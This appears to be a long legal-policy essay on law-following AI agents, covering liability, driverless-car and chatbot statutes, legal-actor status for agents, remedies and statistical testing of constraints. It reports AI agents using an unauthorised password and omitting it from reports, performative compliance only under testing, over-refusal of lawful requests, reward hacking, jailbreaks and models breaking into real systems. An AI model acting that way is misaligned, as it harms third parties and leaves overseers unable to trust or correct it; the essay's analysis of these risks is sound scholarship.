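O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the weakness of liability under government immunity with a prisoner who needs a daily dose of medicine to save his eyesight. To make an example of him for disrespecting a guard, the warden forges a note from the prison doctor, and the pharmacist withholds the medicine. The prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. If the state has strong immunity, he cannot sue it. He can sue the warden personally for violating his constitutional rights, but the state will probably pay on the warden's behalf.

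Suppose an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing. The prisoner cannot sue the agent, because it is not a "person" under the statute. The state is still immune itself, and there is no warden whose debt it would pay. The pharmacist acted in good faith on a forged note. The prisoner gets nothing, only because software has replaced the warden.

A legislature could abolish the immunity, which would be easier than designing a law-following warden. But compensation would not restore the prisoner's sight, and a government may not mind paying. O'Keefe and colleagues say in the Cambridge report that few participants disputed that liability will deter governmental AI agents less than it deters human officials.

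The workshop's more serious objection is to automatic compliance. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and legislators pass many rules without expecting anyone to apply them every time. If software monitored the whole internet for breaches of European data protection law, rules that authorities rarely enforce would restrict people in ways the legislators never intended. Agents that obeyed every such rule literally would have much the same effect. The objection is weak in the warden's case, since nobody wants lenient enforcement of the rule against withholding medicine, but it is a good reason to limit the mandate to a core of serious laws.

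O'Keefe and colleagues think it can be unjust to hold a principal fully responsible for a crime that only the AI agent chose to commit, and an agent that refuses to use illegal means would avoid this problem. The argument is stronger for punishment than for compensation, since employers already pay for their employees' wrongs, even ones they neither ordered nor wanted.

An agent that checks whether its methods are lawful will also refuse some lawful ones. Suppose the supplier had given the company the password for its customer portal, but someone had deleted the email saying so. The agent would find an unexplained password and refuse to use it, and the employee would have to log in herself. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4.5 complied with only 71 to 85 percent of the requests it should have accepted. In a more serious example from the Cambridge report, an autonomous weapon wrongly refuses to engage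 a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it. How well developers prevent unlawful actions without blocking lawful ones may decide whether people accept law-following agents, because an employee whose agent keeps refusing ordinary requests will look for another.

An official who receives an illegal order may refuse because she could go to prison, lose her job or be sued. None of this deters an AI agent. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan discuss Justice Sonia Sotomayor's hypothetical of a president who orders SEAL Team Six, a Navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. The commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, and the threat of prosecution would give them a personal reason to do so. Agents trained only to be loyal might carry out the order. A would-be dictator, who today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, could use agents instead.

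Agents may not fear punishment, but the companies that build and run them do, and those companies can train their agents to comply. This is a fair answer for the company in the supplier example, but it doesn't work for a president who controls the agents and expects immunity.

Training an agent to refuse also creates a risk that fear of punishment does not. Nobody writes the resulting disposition down, and the agent may pick up patterns that nobody intended. The Cambridge workshop considered an agent that learns that men commit more violent crimes than women. It might then refuse a man's request that it would have granted to a woman, which could breach discrimination law in places where an unequal effect is enough. A developer can test for this by sending the same request thousands of times and changing only the requester's sex, but proxies that nobody has thought of are harder to find.

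**The law is more legitimate than a company's values.** Users sometimes want to do harm, so agents need limits that users cannot remove. If those limits don't come from the law, they usually come from values the developer chose. O'Keefe and colleagues recall that in 2024 Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 because Google had tried to make its images more varied. Many people concluded that a few employees were imposing their politics on everyone. Elected legislatures pass laws, anyone can read them, and courts settle disputes about what they mean, which no court does for ethics.

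Someone still has to choose how the agent reads the law. The agent may follow the words of a statute or its purpose, and these can lead to different results. Some rules also divide costs between consumers and companies. A slightly different reading of such a rule moves money from one to the other, and an agent would apply that reading in millions of cases. If the developer makes these choices privately, the company's values still shape the agent's behaviour through its interpretation of the law. If the agents follow the courts instead, a single district judge might change the behaviour of all of them at once, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect powerful people to put pressure on judges as a result.

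Kolt and colleagues limit their claim about legitimacy to democracies governed by the rule of law. An agent that obeyed a dictatorship's laws might report dissidents to the police. They therefore describe legal compliance as a "lower bound" that other constraints should supplement, and say it does not replace liability for developers and deployers.

Given these replies, the case for the proposal is strongest for governments, because liability is weakest there and a refusal can stop an abuse of power that nobody could later undo. It is weaker for private companies, because they can usually be sued and their agents would have to interpret far more of the law's minor rules.

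### Traffic law without a driver

Driverless cars are a good example of a behavioural rule at work, because traffic law already describes in detail how a car must move. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, after it made an illegal U-turn. The officers could not write a ticket because a ticket for a moving violation needs a driver, so they contacted the company and let the car go.

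California had already passed Assembly Bill 1777 to deal with this, but the law did not apply until July 2026. If the same car made the same turn today, the case would go as follows.

1. The officer sees the turn and establishes that the car was driving itself.
2. The officer issues a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. California counts a company that installs the driving system in somebody else's car as the manufacturer, so the notice goes to Waymo and not to the carmaker.
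3. Waymo passes the notice on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars.
4. The department investigates, and can check whether other cars in the fleet have made the same mistake.
5. If it finds a safety problem, it can restrict the company's permit, suspend it or revoke it.

The notice carries no fine, but the department can suspend a company's permit. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, after another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her along the road. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. A fine for a human driver changes the behaviour of one person at most, while a suspension takes every car off the road, and a company can correct a bad turn throughout its fleet with one software update.

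The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in naming who is responsible. Before the government authorises a self-driving car, a company must take responsibility for how the car drives. If the car, while driving itself, makes a turn that would be an offence for a human driver, the person in the driver's seat commits no offence. The Act treats the turn as a traffic infraction, and the regulator can order the company to correct the problem, fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. For journeys without anyone in charge, a licensed operator also has duties. Anyone the car injures can claim from its insurer under a 2018 Act, and the insurer can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

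Under the British Act, a car drives "legally" for the purpose of authorisation if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Parliament thus turned rules that a human driver must always obey into a permitted rate of failure, and made a company responsible for keeping the car below that rate.

An office agent would be harder to police this way. An officer can see an illegal turn, but the supplier may never notice the login. Most traffic offences require no particular state of mind, whereas computer crimes generally require knowledge or intent. Waymo trains the system, runs the fleet and holds the permit, so the notice clearly goes to Waymo. In the supplier example, the developer and the company would each have a reason to argue that it should go to the other.

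### Chatbots, images and red lines

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. It places its duties on the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available to users in the state. If a firm builds a companion app on another company's model, the operator is that firm, not the model's developer.

The statute sets stricter requirements for some behaviours than for others. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. An ordinary timer can do this reliably. Preventing the chatbot from encouraging suicide depends on the model's judgment in unforeseen conversations, and the operator must maintain a protocol for preventing such content, including referrals to crisis services. The operator must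 also take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images. Someone injured by a violation can sue the operator for $1,000 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater. But a single terrible answer does not by itself prove a violation if the operator had a proper protocol and followed it.

Under the EU's ban on systems that make intimate images without consent, a provider with reasonable safeguards is likewise not in breach merely because its system produces one such image.

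Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a much more demanding set of "red lines", behaviours that no AI system may ever show, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computer systems or helping terrorists to build biological weapons. Before releasing a system, the developer would have to show that it will not cross these lines, just as the builder of a nuclear power station must show that the station is safe. If the system crossed a line anyway, the developer would have to take it off the market.

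The red line against breaking into computers covers the supplier's case exactly. Most other rules in this area require a regulator or victim to show that something went wrong, but this one would require the developer to prove before release that its agent does not use other people's passwords, and to keep the agent off the market otherwise. Perhaps no developer could prove this, in which case the rule would amount to a ban on capable agents. Russell accepts this and considers it the developers' problem, while his critics see it as a reason to set a permitted rate, as the British did for cars.

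| Rule | What it demands of the system | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| California's notices for driverless cars | Obey traffic law | The manufacturer, to the state's licensing department |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Keep the risk of traffic infractions acceptably low | The company that took responsibility for the car's driving, and for some journeys a licensed operator |
| California's SB 243 | Give minors regular reminders; avoid content that encourages self-harm | The operator of the chatbot, to injured users |
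| EU ban on intimate imagery | Do not generate such images without consent | The provider if it lacked reasonable safeguards; the deployer if it acted intentionally |
| Russell's red lines (proposed) | Never break into other systems, copy itself without permission or help to build biological weapons | The developer, which must prove compliance before release |

Every rule in the table describes what a machine does, but a company or a person answers for the breach. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also describe model behaviour, to a limited extent. As Kolt and colleagues note, the risks these statutes cover include a model engaging in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The statutes use that description only to define which catastrophic risks a developer must assess, so a small theft by a model does not put its developer in breach.

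### The rules developers write for themselves

Developers have written the most detailed behavioural rules themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command" that determines which prevail when they conflict. In the example, the company's instructions to the agent would prevail over the employee's, and OpenAI's own rules over both. Anthropic's original constitution for Claude borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. According to Kolt and colleagues, it contained conflicting values and gave little guidance on resolving the conflicts. The revised version of 2026 is meant to correct this, but no longer incorporates legal texts in the same way.

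These documents affect behaviour more directly than a statute does, because the company that writes them also trains the model. Kolt and colleagues object that the choice of principles is often opaque and lacks sufficient public input. Proponents of law-following AI prefer the law to a company's values, but any model instructed to obey the law today has that instruction because a company chose to write it, and the company can delete it at any time.

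Outsiders have few ways to enforce a specification. Suppose the developer's specification states that its agents never use passwords nobody gave them. The supplier cannot sue for breach of that statement, because it has no contract with the developer. The company that licensed the agent could ask to make the statement a term of the licence, but a small customer has little power to insist. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which would cover a developer that advertised the rule while knowingly training its agents to ignore it. It would probably not cover an honest developer whose agent occasionally breaks the rule, especially if the developer had published the failure rate. SB 53 penalises large developers that do not follow their own published safety frameworks, but a specification is not part of the framework unless the developer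 includes it.

The specification is more useful to the supplier as evidence. In a negligence claim, it shows that the developer had thought of stray passwords and considered their use unacceptable. American product law may offer a stronger basis for liability, because a product that departs from its intended design has a manufacturing defect, and the maker is liable however careful it was. If a court treated the specification as the intended design, the developer could be strictly liable for physical injury or property damage caused by any departure from it, but usually not for a purely financial loss like the supplier's.

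Penalising developers when their systems depart from their own specifications would give private rules legal force, but it would also put the developers that write the clearest rules at a disadvantage. It would be much harder to show that an agent had broken a promise to "act responsibly" than a rule against using other people's passwords. To prevent this, a legislature would have to prescribe some of what a specification must contain, and it would then be writing the behavioural rule itself.

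## Whether the model itself can bear a legal duty

Most rules about a model's behaviour bind a company, but O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties on the AI agent itself. This would be new because, as they point out, modern law ultimately addresses its commands to human beings, even when it regulates a corporation or protects an animal.

### Legal actors, persons and tools

An entity is a legal actor only if the law treats some actions as the entity's own and imposes duties on it. A court can then decide whether those actions breached those duties. A legal person also has rights.

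The law already gives rights to some people who have few or no legal duties, such as young children and people in a coma. O'Keefe and colleagues reason that an entity could likewise have legal duties without having rights. They would impose such duties on AI agents that can reason about the law and change their behaviour accordingly.

| Entity | Can its own acts break the law? | Does it have legal rights? |
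|---|---|---|
| A knife | No | No |
| A dog | No | Few; the law protects it mainly by placing duties on people |
| A corporation | Yes, through the people who act for it | Yes |
| An adult human | Yes | Yes |
| An AI agent as a legal actor | Yes | Not necessarily |

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an ordinary knife is not to blame for a stabbing. But if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so. This is their reply to the objection that an AI agent is a tool and so cannot be blamed for how it is used. A dog would not qualify for a legal duty because, although it acts on its own, it cannot work out what a statute requires.

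The knife example shows that a command to an agent can make sense, but not that it achieves more than a design mandate, since a legislature could equally require manufacturers to make knives that retract.

### What the status would add to the supplier's case

Suppose the supplier relies on a computer crime law that requires knowledge. Neither the employee nor anyone at the developer knew about the login. The agent had all the relevant information, because it had found the password and had no instruction to use it, but under present law it cannot commit the offence. If the agent were a legal actor, a court could find that the login was unlawful and then consider who should answer for it.

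A duty of result on the developer to keep its agents out of other people's systems would fill this gap more simply, but a legislature would have to anticipate the login and write a rule against it. It would need further rules for an agent that lied about the company's finances to get a discount, or defamed the supplier in an email to a competitor. Legal actor status would subject agents to many of the laws that already bind people, without a new rule for each wrong.

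Giving AI agents legal duties of their own would also make clear what they have to do to follow the law. An agent instructed to obey the laws that apply to it could correctly conclude that a computer crime statute applies only to persons, and so not to the agent. The instruction makes sense if the agent has its own legal duties, or if the developer tells it to behave as though it were a person. Any developer can already give that instruction, so this benefit does not depend on changing the law.

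### How a court could find intent

The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, generally requires a defendant to have acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Whether an AI agent can act in any of these ways is controversial. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish two approaches in their report on the Cambridge workshop.

A realist asks what the subject actually experienced, so to convict the agent, a realist judge would have to establish that it knew, in the way a person knows, that it had no right to use the password. An interpretivist asks which beliefs and goals best explain the subject's behaviour, an approach often associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". If the agent searched the mailbox for passwords, immediately tried one and then left the login out of its report to the employee, an interpretivist judge could conclude that it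 knew it lacked permission, and would not need to decide whether it experienced anything.

In a poll at the workshop, participants split evenly between realism and interpretivism for humans. For AI systems, most endorsed some form of interpretivism, although many were sceptical about attributing mental states to them.

O'Keefe and colleagues think the law should use whichever approach best protects people. Courts already infer human intent from outward evidence, and they attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. A court could presume that an AI agent "knows" any information it received while running. It could also consider the agent's instructions, its training and the reasoning that many models write out before they act.

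The agent's written reasoning is better evidence of guilt than of innocence. If the agent had written that the password belonged to the supplier but would get it the price list, the supplier would have a strong case. The absence of such a statement would prove little, because researchers do not know how accurately the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the action.

O'Keefe and colleagues also consider dropping the mental element. An agent would commit an offence if it did the forbidden act when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. They suggest marking such offences with an asterisk to distinguish them from the human versions. In the login example, this would be easier than establishing intent, since the court would only need to know what the agent did and what information it had.

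### Ayres and Balkin's alternative

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that present AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, and that the people and companies behind them are the responsible parties. They worry that companies could escape liability by using programs wherever the law requires intent.

Courts have two ways of dealing with intentions they cannot observe. They can ascribe an intention, as when they treat someone who knows that her act is substantially certain to cause an injury as having intended it. Or they can ignore the person's actual thoughts and compare her conduct with that of a reasonable person. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI programs. Where necessary, courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where an offence requires purpose,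 knowledge or recklessness from a human, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably.

They would not require proof of actual intent because they think such requirements exist mainly to protect human freedom. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Without this rule, people might keep quiet for fear of making an honest mistake. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the Supreme Court similarly required prosecutors to prove at least recklessness, meaning the speaker was aware that others could regard the messages as threats and sent them anyway. A program has no political liberty to lose and does not censor itself out of fear.

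That argument is persuasive about the program but less so about the employee, who can lose her liberty. If she could go to prison because an agent did something that a more careful user would have foreseen, she might avoid using agents even for harmless tasks. Objective standards are therefore easier to defend for compensation than for criminal punishment. Ayres and Balkin partly allow for this, since they would apply ordinary defamation law, with some adjustments, to a person who publishes what a chatbot wrote, because people, unlike programs, have intentions.

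They illustrate the approach with a chatbot that invents a list of crimes when someone asks about another person's record. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product, and ask whether its designers chose the training data carefully, tested the model and filtered its answers. They argue that comparing it to a careless journalist would be a mistake, because a language model does not investigate its sources before answering.

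The absence of a human decision does not always help the company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal district court declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. O'Keefe and colleagues report that the court took seriously the argument that protected speech requires a human who chose to express something.

In the supplier's case, the two proposals differ most if the developer and the company were both careful. The agent would then be in breach under the test with the asterisk, but nobody would be under the test of reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin also hold, however, that principals are liable for what agents do on their behalf, and that replacing a human agent with software should not lower anyone's duty of care. If a court applied these principles to the login, the company might have to pay under either proposal, so it would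 matter little whether the agent had a mind.

### Remedies against a machine

Even if a court can find that an agent broke the law, it still needs a remedy. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) examines how the usual remedies apply when the wrongdoer is a robot, a term the paper uses broadly enough to include software.

Robots have no money, so someone else has to pay any damages awarded against them. The threat of damages, however large, deters a robot only if it is designed to take that cost into account.

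Lemley and Casey describe engineers who were training a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they switched it off and carried it back in. This rewarded the behaviour they were trying to prevent, and the drone learned to leave the circle as a way to reach the centre. Whether a sanction improves a model's behaviour depends on how the developer trains the model to respond to it, and a court does not control that training.

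**Injunctions.** An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. Current models can read such an order directly, although Lemley and Casey expected that it would have to be translated into code. Someone still has to give the model the order or train it to comply, and the company that runs the agent may be unable to retrain the model. In practice, the court has to direct its order to whoever can make the change.

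The order must also be specific, because American courts cannot simply order a defendant to obey the law. The judge in the supplier's case might therefore prohibit the agent from using any password that the company has not registered for it. That would stop the login, but it would also stop the agent from using a password that the supplier had just sent the company and the company had not yet registered.

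A broader order could have worse side effects. In Lemley and Casey's example, a driverless car ordered never to hit a pedestrian might avoid ordinary streets altogether and add traffic to crowded motorways. Lemley and Casey want courts to give companies time to test a change before it takes effect.

Lemley and Casey call shutting down an AI system the "robot death penalty". A shutdown would have to apply to every copy running the same code, because deleting only one would leave identical copies running. They think it should be rare, since it destroys a system's useful abilities along with the harmful ones. It could also deprive other customers of a product without giving them a hearing. Unlike an execution, it can be reversed if someone keeps a copy of the code and can repair it.

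A court could order a dangerous model withdrawn without treating it as a legal actor or deciding whether it had broken the law. Lemley and Casey note that courts already order the killing of pets that repeatedly attack others, though pets have no legal duties.

### Giving the agent assets of its own

Another possibility is to give the agent money that it can lose. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) compares legal actors with Spanish "entities without legal personality", which include investment funds and the owners' communities of apartment buildings. These entities have tax numbers, can hold separate assets, and can be sued or fined in their own names. She finds the same features in Britain's authorised unit trusts, a type of pooled investment fund, although claims against these trusts go through a manager or trustee.

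An AI agent registered in this way would have a legal representative and a separate pool of assets, such as money reserved for computing. Just as Spanish investment funds need the securities regulator's approval before they can operate, an agent could need a certificate before deployment, and a new review after substantial retraining. If it repeatedly attempted unlawful acts, a regulator could revoke its licence to use computing power or place the agent under outside administration.

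These examples show that courts can handle claims against an entity that is not a legal person. But the money would still come from a company, and a person would manage it. Hernandez Delgado also chose these models partly because the people connected with such entities are not automatically liable for their debts. Suppose the login costs the supplier $200,000 and the agent's fund contains $50,000. If the supplier could claim only against the fund, it would lose $150,000, and the company would have limited its liability to the $50,000 it set aside. To prevent this, the law would have to keep the companies liable for the remainder or require a much larger fund, which would work like compulsory insurance.

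Hernandez Delgado thinks the legal side of law-following AI is the most feasible part. She is more doubtful that training can produce lasting obedience, and uses "performative compliance" to describe agents that behave lawfully only while someone is testing them.

She also doubts that relying on the law avoids disputes about values. An agent that follows the letter of a law may find a legal way to defeat its purpose. To follow the spirit, it must judge what the law is for, which she thinks requires much the same moral and social reasoning as following human values directly.

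### Duties without rights

Some participants at the Cambridge workshop thought that an agent could not fairly have duties without some rights. If a court were to decide whether an agent broke the law, the agent might need a lawyer and the right to raise defences and appeal. If the supplier had in fact given the company permission to use the password, the agent would have a complete defence, but somebody would have to present it.

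The company would normally argue the agent's side, because it would otherwise have to pay. But if it could reduce its own penalty by blaming the agent, it might prefer to say nothing, and the court would have to appoint someone else to do it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents would probably need some rights of this kind, though many fewer than most legal persons have.

A court can allow a defence just to reach the right verdict, without assuming that the agent has any interests. Whether duties without rights would be unjust to the agent is harder to answer because it depends on whether AI systems can have interests that deserve protection. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this open. They acknowledge that the historical precedent is slavery, under which the law imposed duties on people and denied them rights, and they firmly reject it as a model. They also think it may be hard to withhold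 rights from agents indefinitely once agents play a large part in economic and social life.

### Property and contracts for AI systems

Some scholars propose giving private-law rights, such as the right to own property, to AI agents whose goals differ from those their developers intended. An agent that cannot own or exchange anything has few lawful ways to pursue such goals, and it may come into conflict with people. If its property is secure, it may do better by trading, which also benefits the people it trades with. O'Keefe and colleagues describe these proposals as a possible alternative if law-following AI does not arrive in time or does not work.

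AI agents may come to use contracts and courts even when they only carry out a principal's instructions. In an example from *Superintelligence and Law*, an agent buys market data for a start-up and demands a refund or goes to court if the seller does not deliver. The agent needs a way to make and enforce contracts for the company, but it does not need to keep any of the proceeds.

Hernandez Delgado describes a scheme, drafted by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, that would reward an agent without giving it rights. A human customer would contract with trusted intermediaries to provide a benefit if the agent met agreed conditions. The intermediaries would separately promise the agent that they would pass the benefit on in the form it requested. A court could enforce the customer's contract but not the intermediaries' promise to the agent.

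Property and rewards can influence an agent only if they would help it achieve its goals. The agent in the supplier example was carrying out the employee's request and had no evident use for money of its own, so the prospect of losing a bank account would probably not have stopped it from using the password. These proposals suit the agents their supporters fear better than they suit agents that break the law while doing an ordinary job.

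### Would developers escape attention?

Critics worry that if the law treats the model as a wrongdoer, people will pay less attention to its developer. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that recognising agents as actors makes it clearer that developers and principals are creating and directing things that act. They add that if agents had no duties, a company could give software a job that a human would have had to do lawfully.

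That is a good answer in theory, but legislatures and courts could still use the agent's legal status to reduce the developer's responsibility. One proposal that O'Keefe and colleagues report would lower the developer's standard of care the more reasonably the AI system behaved. A developer that tested its agent carelessly might then benefit from the agent's good conduct. A law that makes agents legal actors should therefore specify that an agent's breach does not excuse anyone else, much as California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously.

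The other danger is that nobody can find a responsible person. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personality for AI is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, she writes, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents can act without legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human responsible for them. On this view, a rule requiring every agent to have a named responsible person would help the supplier more than a rule giving the agent duties.

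### A standard for the model's act

Even if a company pays every fine and every award of damages, a court can still use the agent's duty as a standard for judging the login. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a way to do this without making AI systems legal persons. The law firm Jones Walker summarises the argument as saying that whether an entity is a person with rights is separate from how the law assigns intent and responsibility. Under the proposal, courts would weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Gervais and Nay think this achieves what supporters of AI personhood want in practice.

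The standard could also be statistical, as in one proposal in the workshop report that would treat an AI system's behaviour as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the combined average for all humans and AI systems doing the same kind of work. Suppose people make harmful unauthorised logins in 10 of every 100,000 price searches, and AI agents in 50. If people and agents each do half the searches, the combined rate is 30, and a model with a rate of 45 fails. If agents later do 90% of the searches, the combined rate rises to 46 and the same model passes, although it is no safer.

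Lemley and Casey suggest comparing robots with others of their type, and perhaps shutting down the worst 10 percent of each type every year. That would push developers to keep improving, but it could remove a safe model merely because its competitors were safer. A fixed human benchmark would avoid this problem.

Error rates are useful for deciding whether a model should stay on the market, but they cannot show whether a particular login was wrongful. To decide that, a court could ask whether the login would have been unlawful if an employee with the same information had done it. A legislature can adopt this kind of test without making the model a legal actor, as the Rhode Island bill on developer liability does. In the supplier's case, an employee who knowingly used someone else's password without permission would probably have broken the law. A court that reached the same conclusion about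 the agent's login could then decide whether the developer, the company or both should be liable.

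## How far a developer can guarantee that a model keeps to its constraints

The developer is best placed to say in advance how often its agent will use a password that nobody gave it, whichever company the law holds responsible for the login. The developer may want to tell customers that this never or hardly ever happens. A guarantee is a justified claim that a behaviour will not occur, or will occur below a stated rate, under stated conditions. A developer can try to justify one with a proof, a statistical bound or a record of its own efforts.

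A mathematical proof shows that no input within a defined range can produce the forbidden behaviour. In the supplier example, it would show that the agent never submits a password unless the company has registered it. A statistical bound uses test results to calculate an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs, at a stated level of confidence. The developer might claim, for instance, that its agent uses unregistered passwords in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. Documented best effort is a record of what the developer did to prevent the behaviour, including the training it ran and the failures it found and fixed. Such a record doesn't guarantee or measure how the agent behaves, but a developer without one would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

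With current language models, developers have much less choice over the level of assurance than Kolt and colleagues suggest. Kolt and colleagues treat it as a design choice between probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees, to be made by whoever builds a system to follow the law.

### What a proof could cover

Engineers have proved that certain programs, including compilers and the core of an operating system, have particular properties of behaviour. People who doubt that anyone can prove an AI system safe often cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It shows that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, such as never sending a password. Somebody may still be able to prove the property for one particular program.

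A language model accepts inputs of limited length and performs a limited number of calculations on each, so Rice's theorem does not rule out checking every possible input in principle. But a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments allows 10^5,000 different inputs of 1,000 fragments, which is too many to check in practice.

Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified parts of an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, whose networks had 300 neurons each. One property was that a certain output stays below a fixed threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Every term in that property is a number that the network receives or produces. This is not true of the rule "do not use a password that nobody gave you". Whether the supplier gave the company the password depends on events outside the model, and the agent's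 files may contain no record of those events if someone has deleted the supplier's email.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a way to guarantee limits on a system's behaviour. Researchers would write a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts and specify precisely which outcomes are unacceptable. A verifier would then check that, within the modelled world, the system keeps the probability of those outcomes below a stated limit. The resulting proof is only as good as the model of the world, and although engineers have good equations for a chemical plant, nobody has them for how people behave in an office.

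A developer can more easily prove how the software around the model behaves than how the model itself behaves. Suppose the agent can log in only through a small program that accepts only the company's registered passwords. Engineers could verify that program completely, and it would prevent the login in the example. The proof would not cover other things the agent might do with the password, such as pasting it into an email, or show that the model respects the supplier's rights.

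Users who set out to defeat a language model's constraints often succeed. Yotam Wolf and colleagues showed in 2023 that, under certain assumptions, if training makes a behaviour rare without eliminating it, some inputs will still bring it out. A developer therefore can't guarantee that a model meeting those assumptions will never show the behaviour. The result doesn't measure how often an agent will misbehave in ordinary use, such as when an employee asks it for a price list.

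Hernandez Delgado concludes that nobody has a robust method for guaranteeing in advance that a model will follow the law. She notes that even the proponents of law-following AI accept that current training cannot reliably produce AI that follows the law. A developer can therefore hope, at best, for a statistical bound on the behaviour of the model itself.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the developer runs its agent through n test tasks, each containing a stray password, and the agent never uses one. Let p be the unknown probability that it uses the password in such a task. If the trials are independent, the probability of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a clean record very unlikely, so the developer can reject, with 95 percent confidence, every value of p that would have given a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value it cannot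 reject satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 30,000 trials without a breach, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. If customers give the agent 10 million such tasks a day, it could breach its constraints up to 1,000 times a day. To lower that maximum to one breach a day, the developer needs about 30 million trials without a breach.

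| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Breaches per day at 10 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The figures are upper limits, so the true rate may be far lower or even zero. The developer can't show that it is lower without running more trials, and trials of long tasks take a lot of computation. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on office tasks that took dozens of steps in *Unfinished-Bench*. When software repeatedly prompted the agents to continue, the median run used 934,000 tokens (fragments of text) of input. Thirty million runs of that length would use about 28 trillion input tokens.

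A single failure in 30,000 trials raises the ceiling from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or nearly 1,600 breaches a day. The developer will probably retrain the agent to fix the fault, but that produces a new model, which the old trials did not test. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. Suppose the developer tests 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Each version has a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. If the developer releases that version and reports only its record, the claim of 95 percent confidence is false.

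### When the bound does not hold

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the agent behaves the same way on both.

Trials are often less independent than they look, because developers reuse the same situations. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested agents on 40 scenarios, each worded in two ways. The judges found no deliberate violation in any of the 80 runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. An agent that passes one wording may well pass the other for the same reason, so Li and colleagues based the ceiling on the violation rate on 40 scenarios rather than 80 runs. They put it at 8.81 percent, using a slightly stricter formula than the rule of three, which gives 7.5 percent.

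This correction can be large. If the developer's 30,000 trials consist of 300 situations repeated 100 times each, and the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, the developer has in effect run 300 trials. The ceiling is then 1 percent, or 100,000 breaches a day.

The test tasks may also differ from real ones. Suppose the developer tests the agent on 30,000 ordinary office tasks, and only 1 in 1,000 contains a stray password. The agent has had only about 30 chances to misuse a password, so it may do so as often as one time in ten. The overall ceiling of 1 in 10,000 still holds as long as stray passwords remain that rare. If a new customer's mailboxes contain ten times as many, the same agent has a ceiling ten times higher for that customer.

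A developer may also fail to anticipate a kind of situation. After several of its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tested the models on an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Anthropic says that building tests that give a representative picture of a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem.

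Tests of a single agent may also be a poor guide to how several agents behave together. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents do. The blog also describes a method that searches for types of request on which a model reliably departs from its intended character. This search can find failures that random testing would miss, but the rule of three doesn't apply to its results because the requests aren't a random sample.

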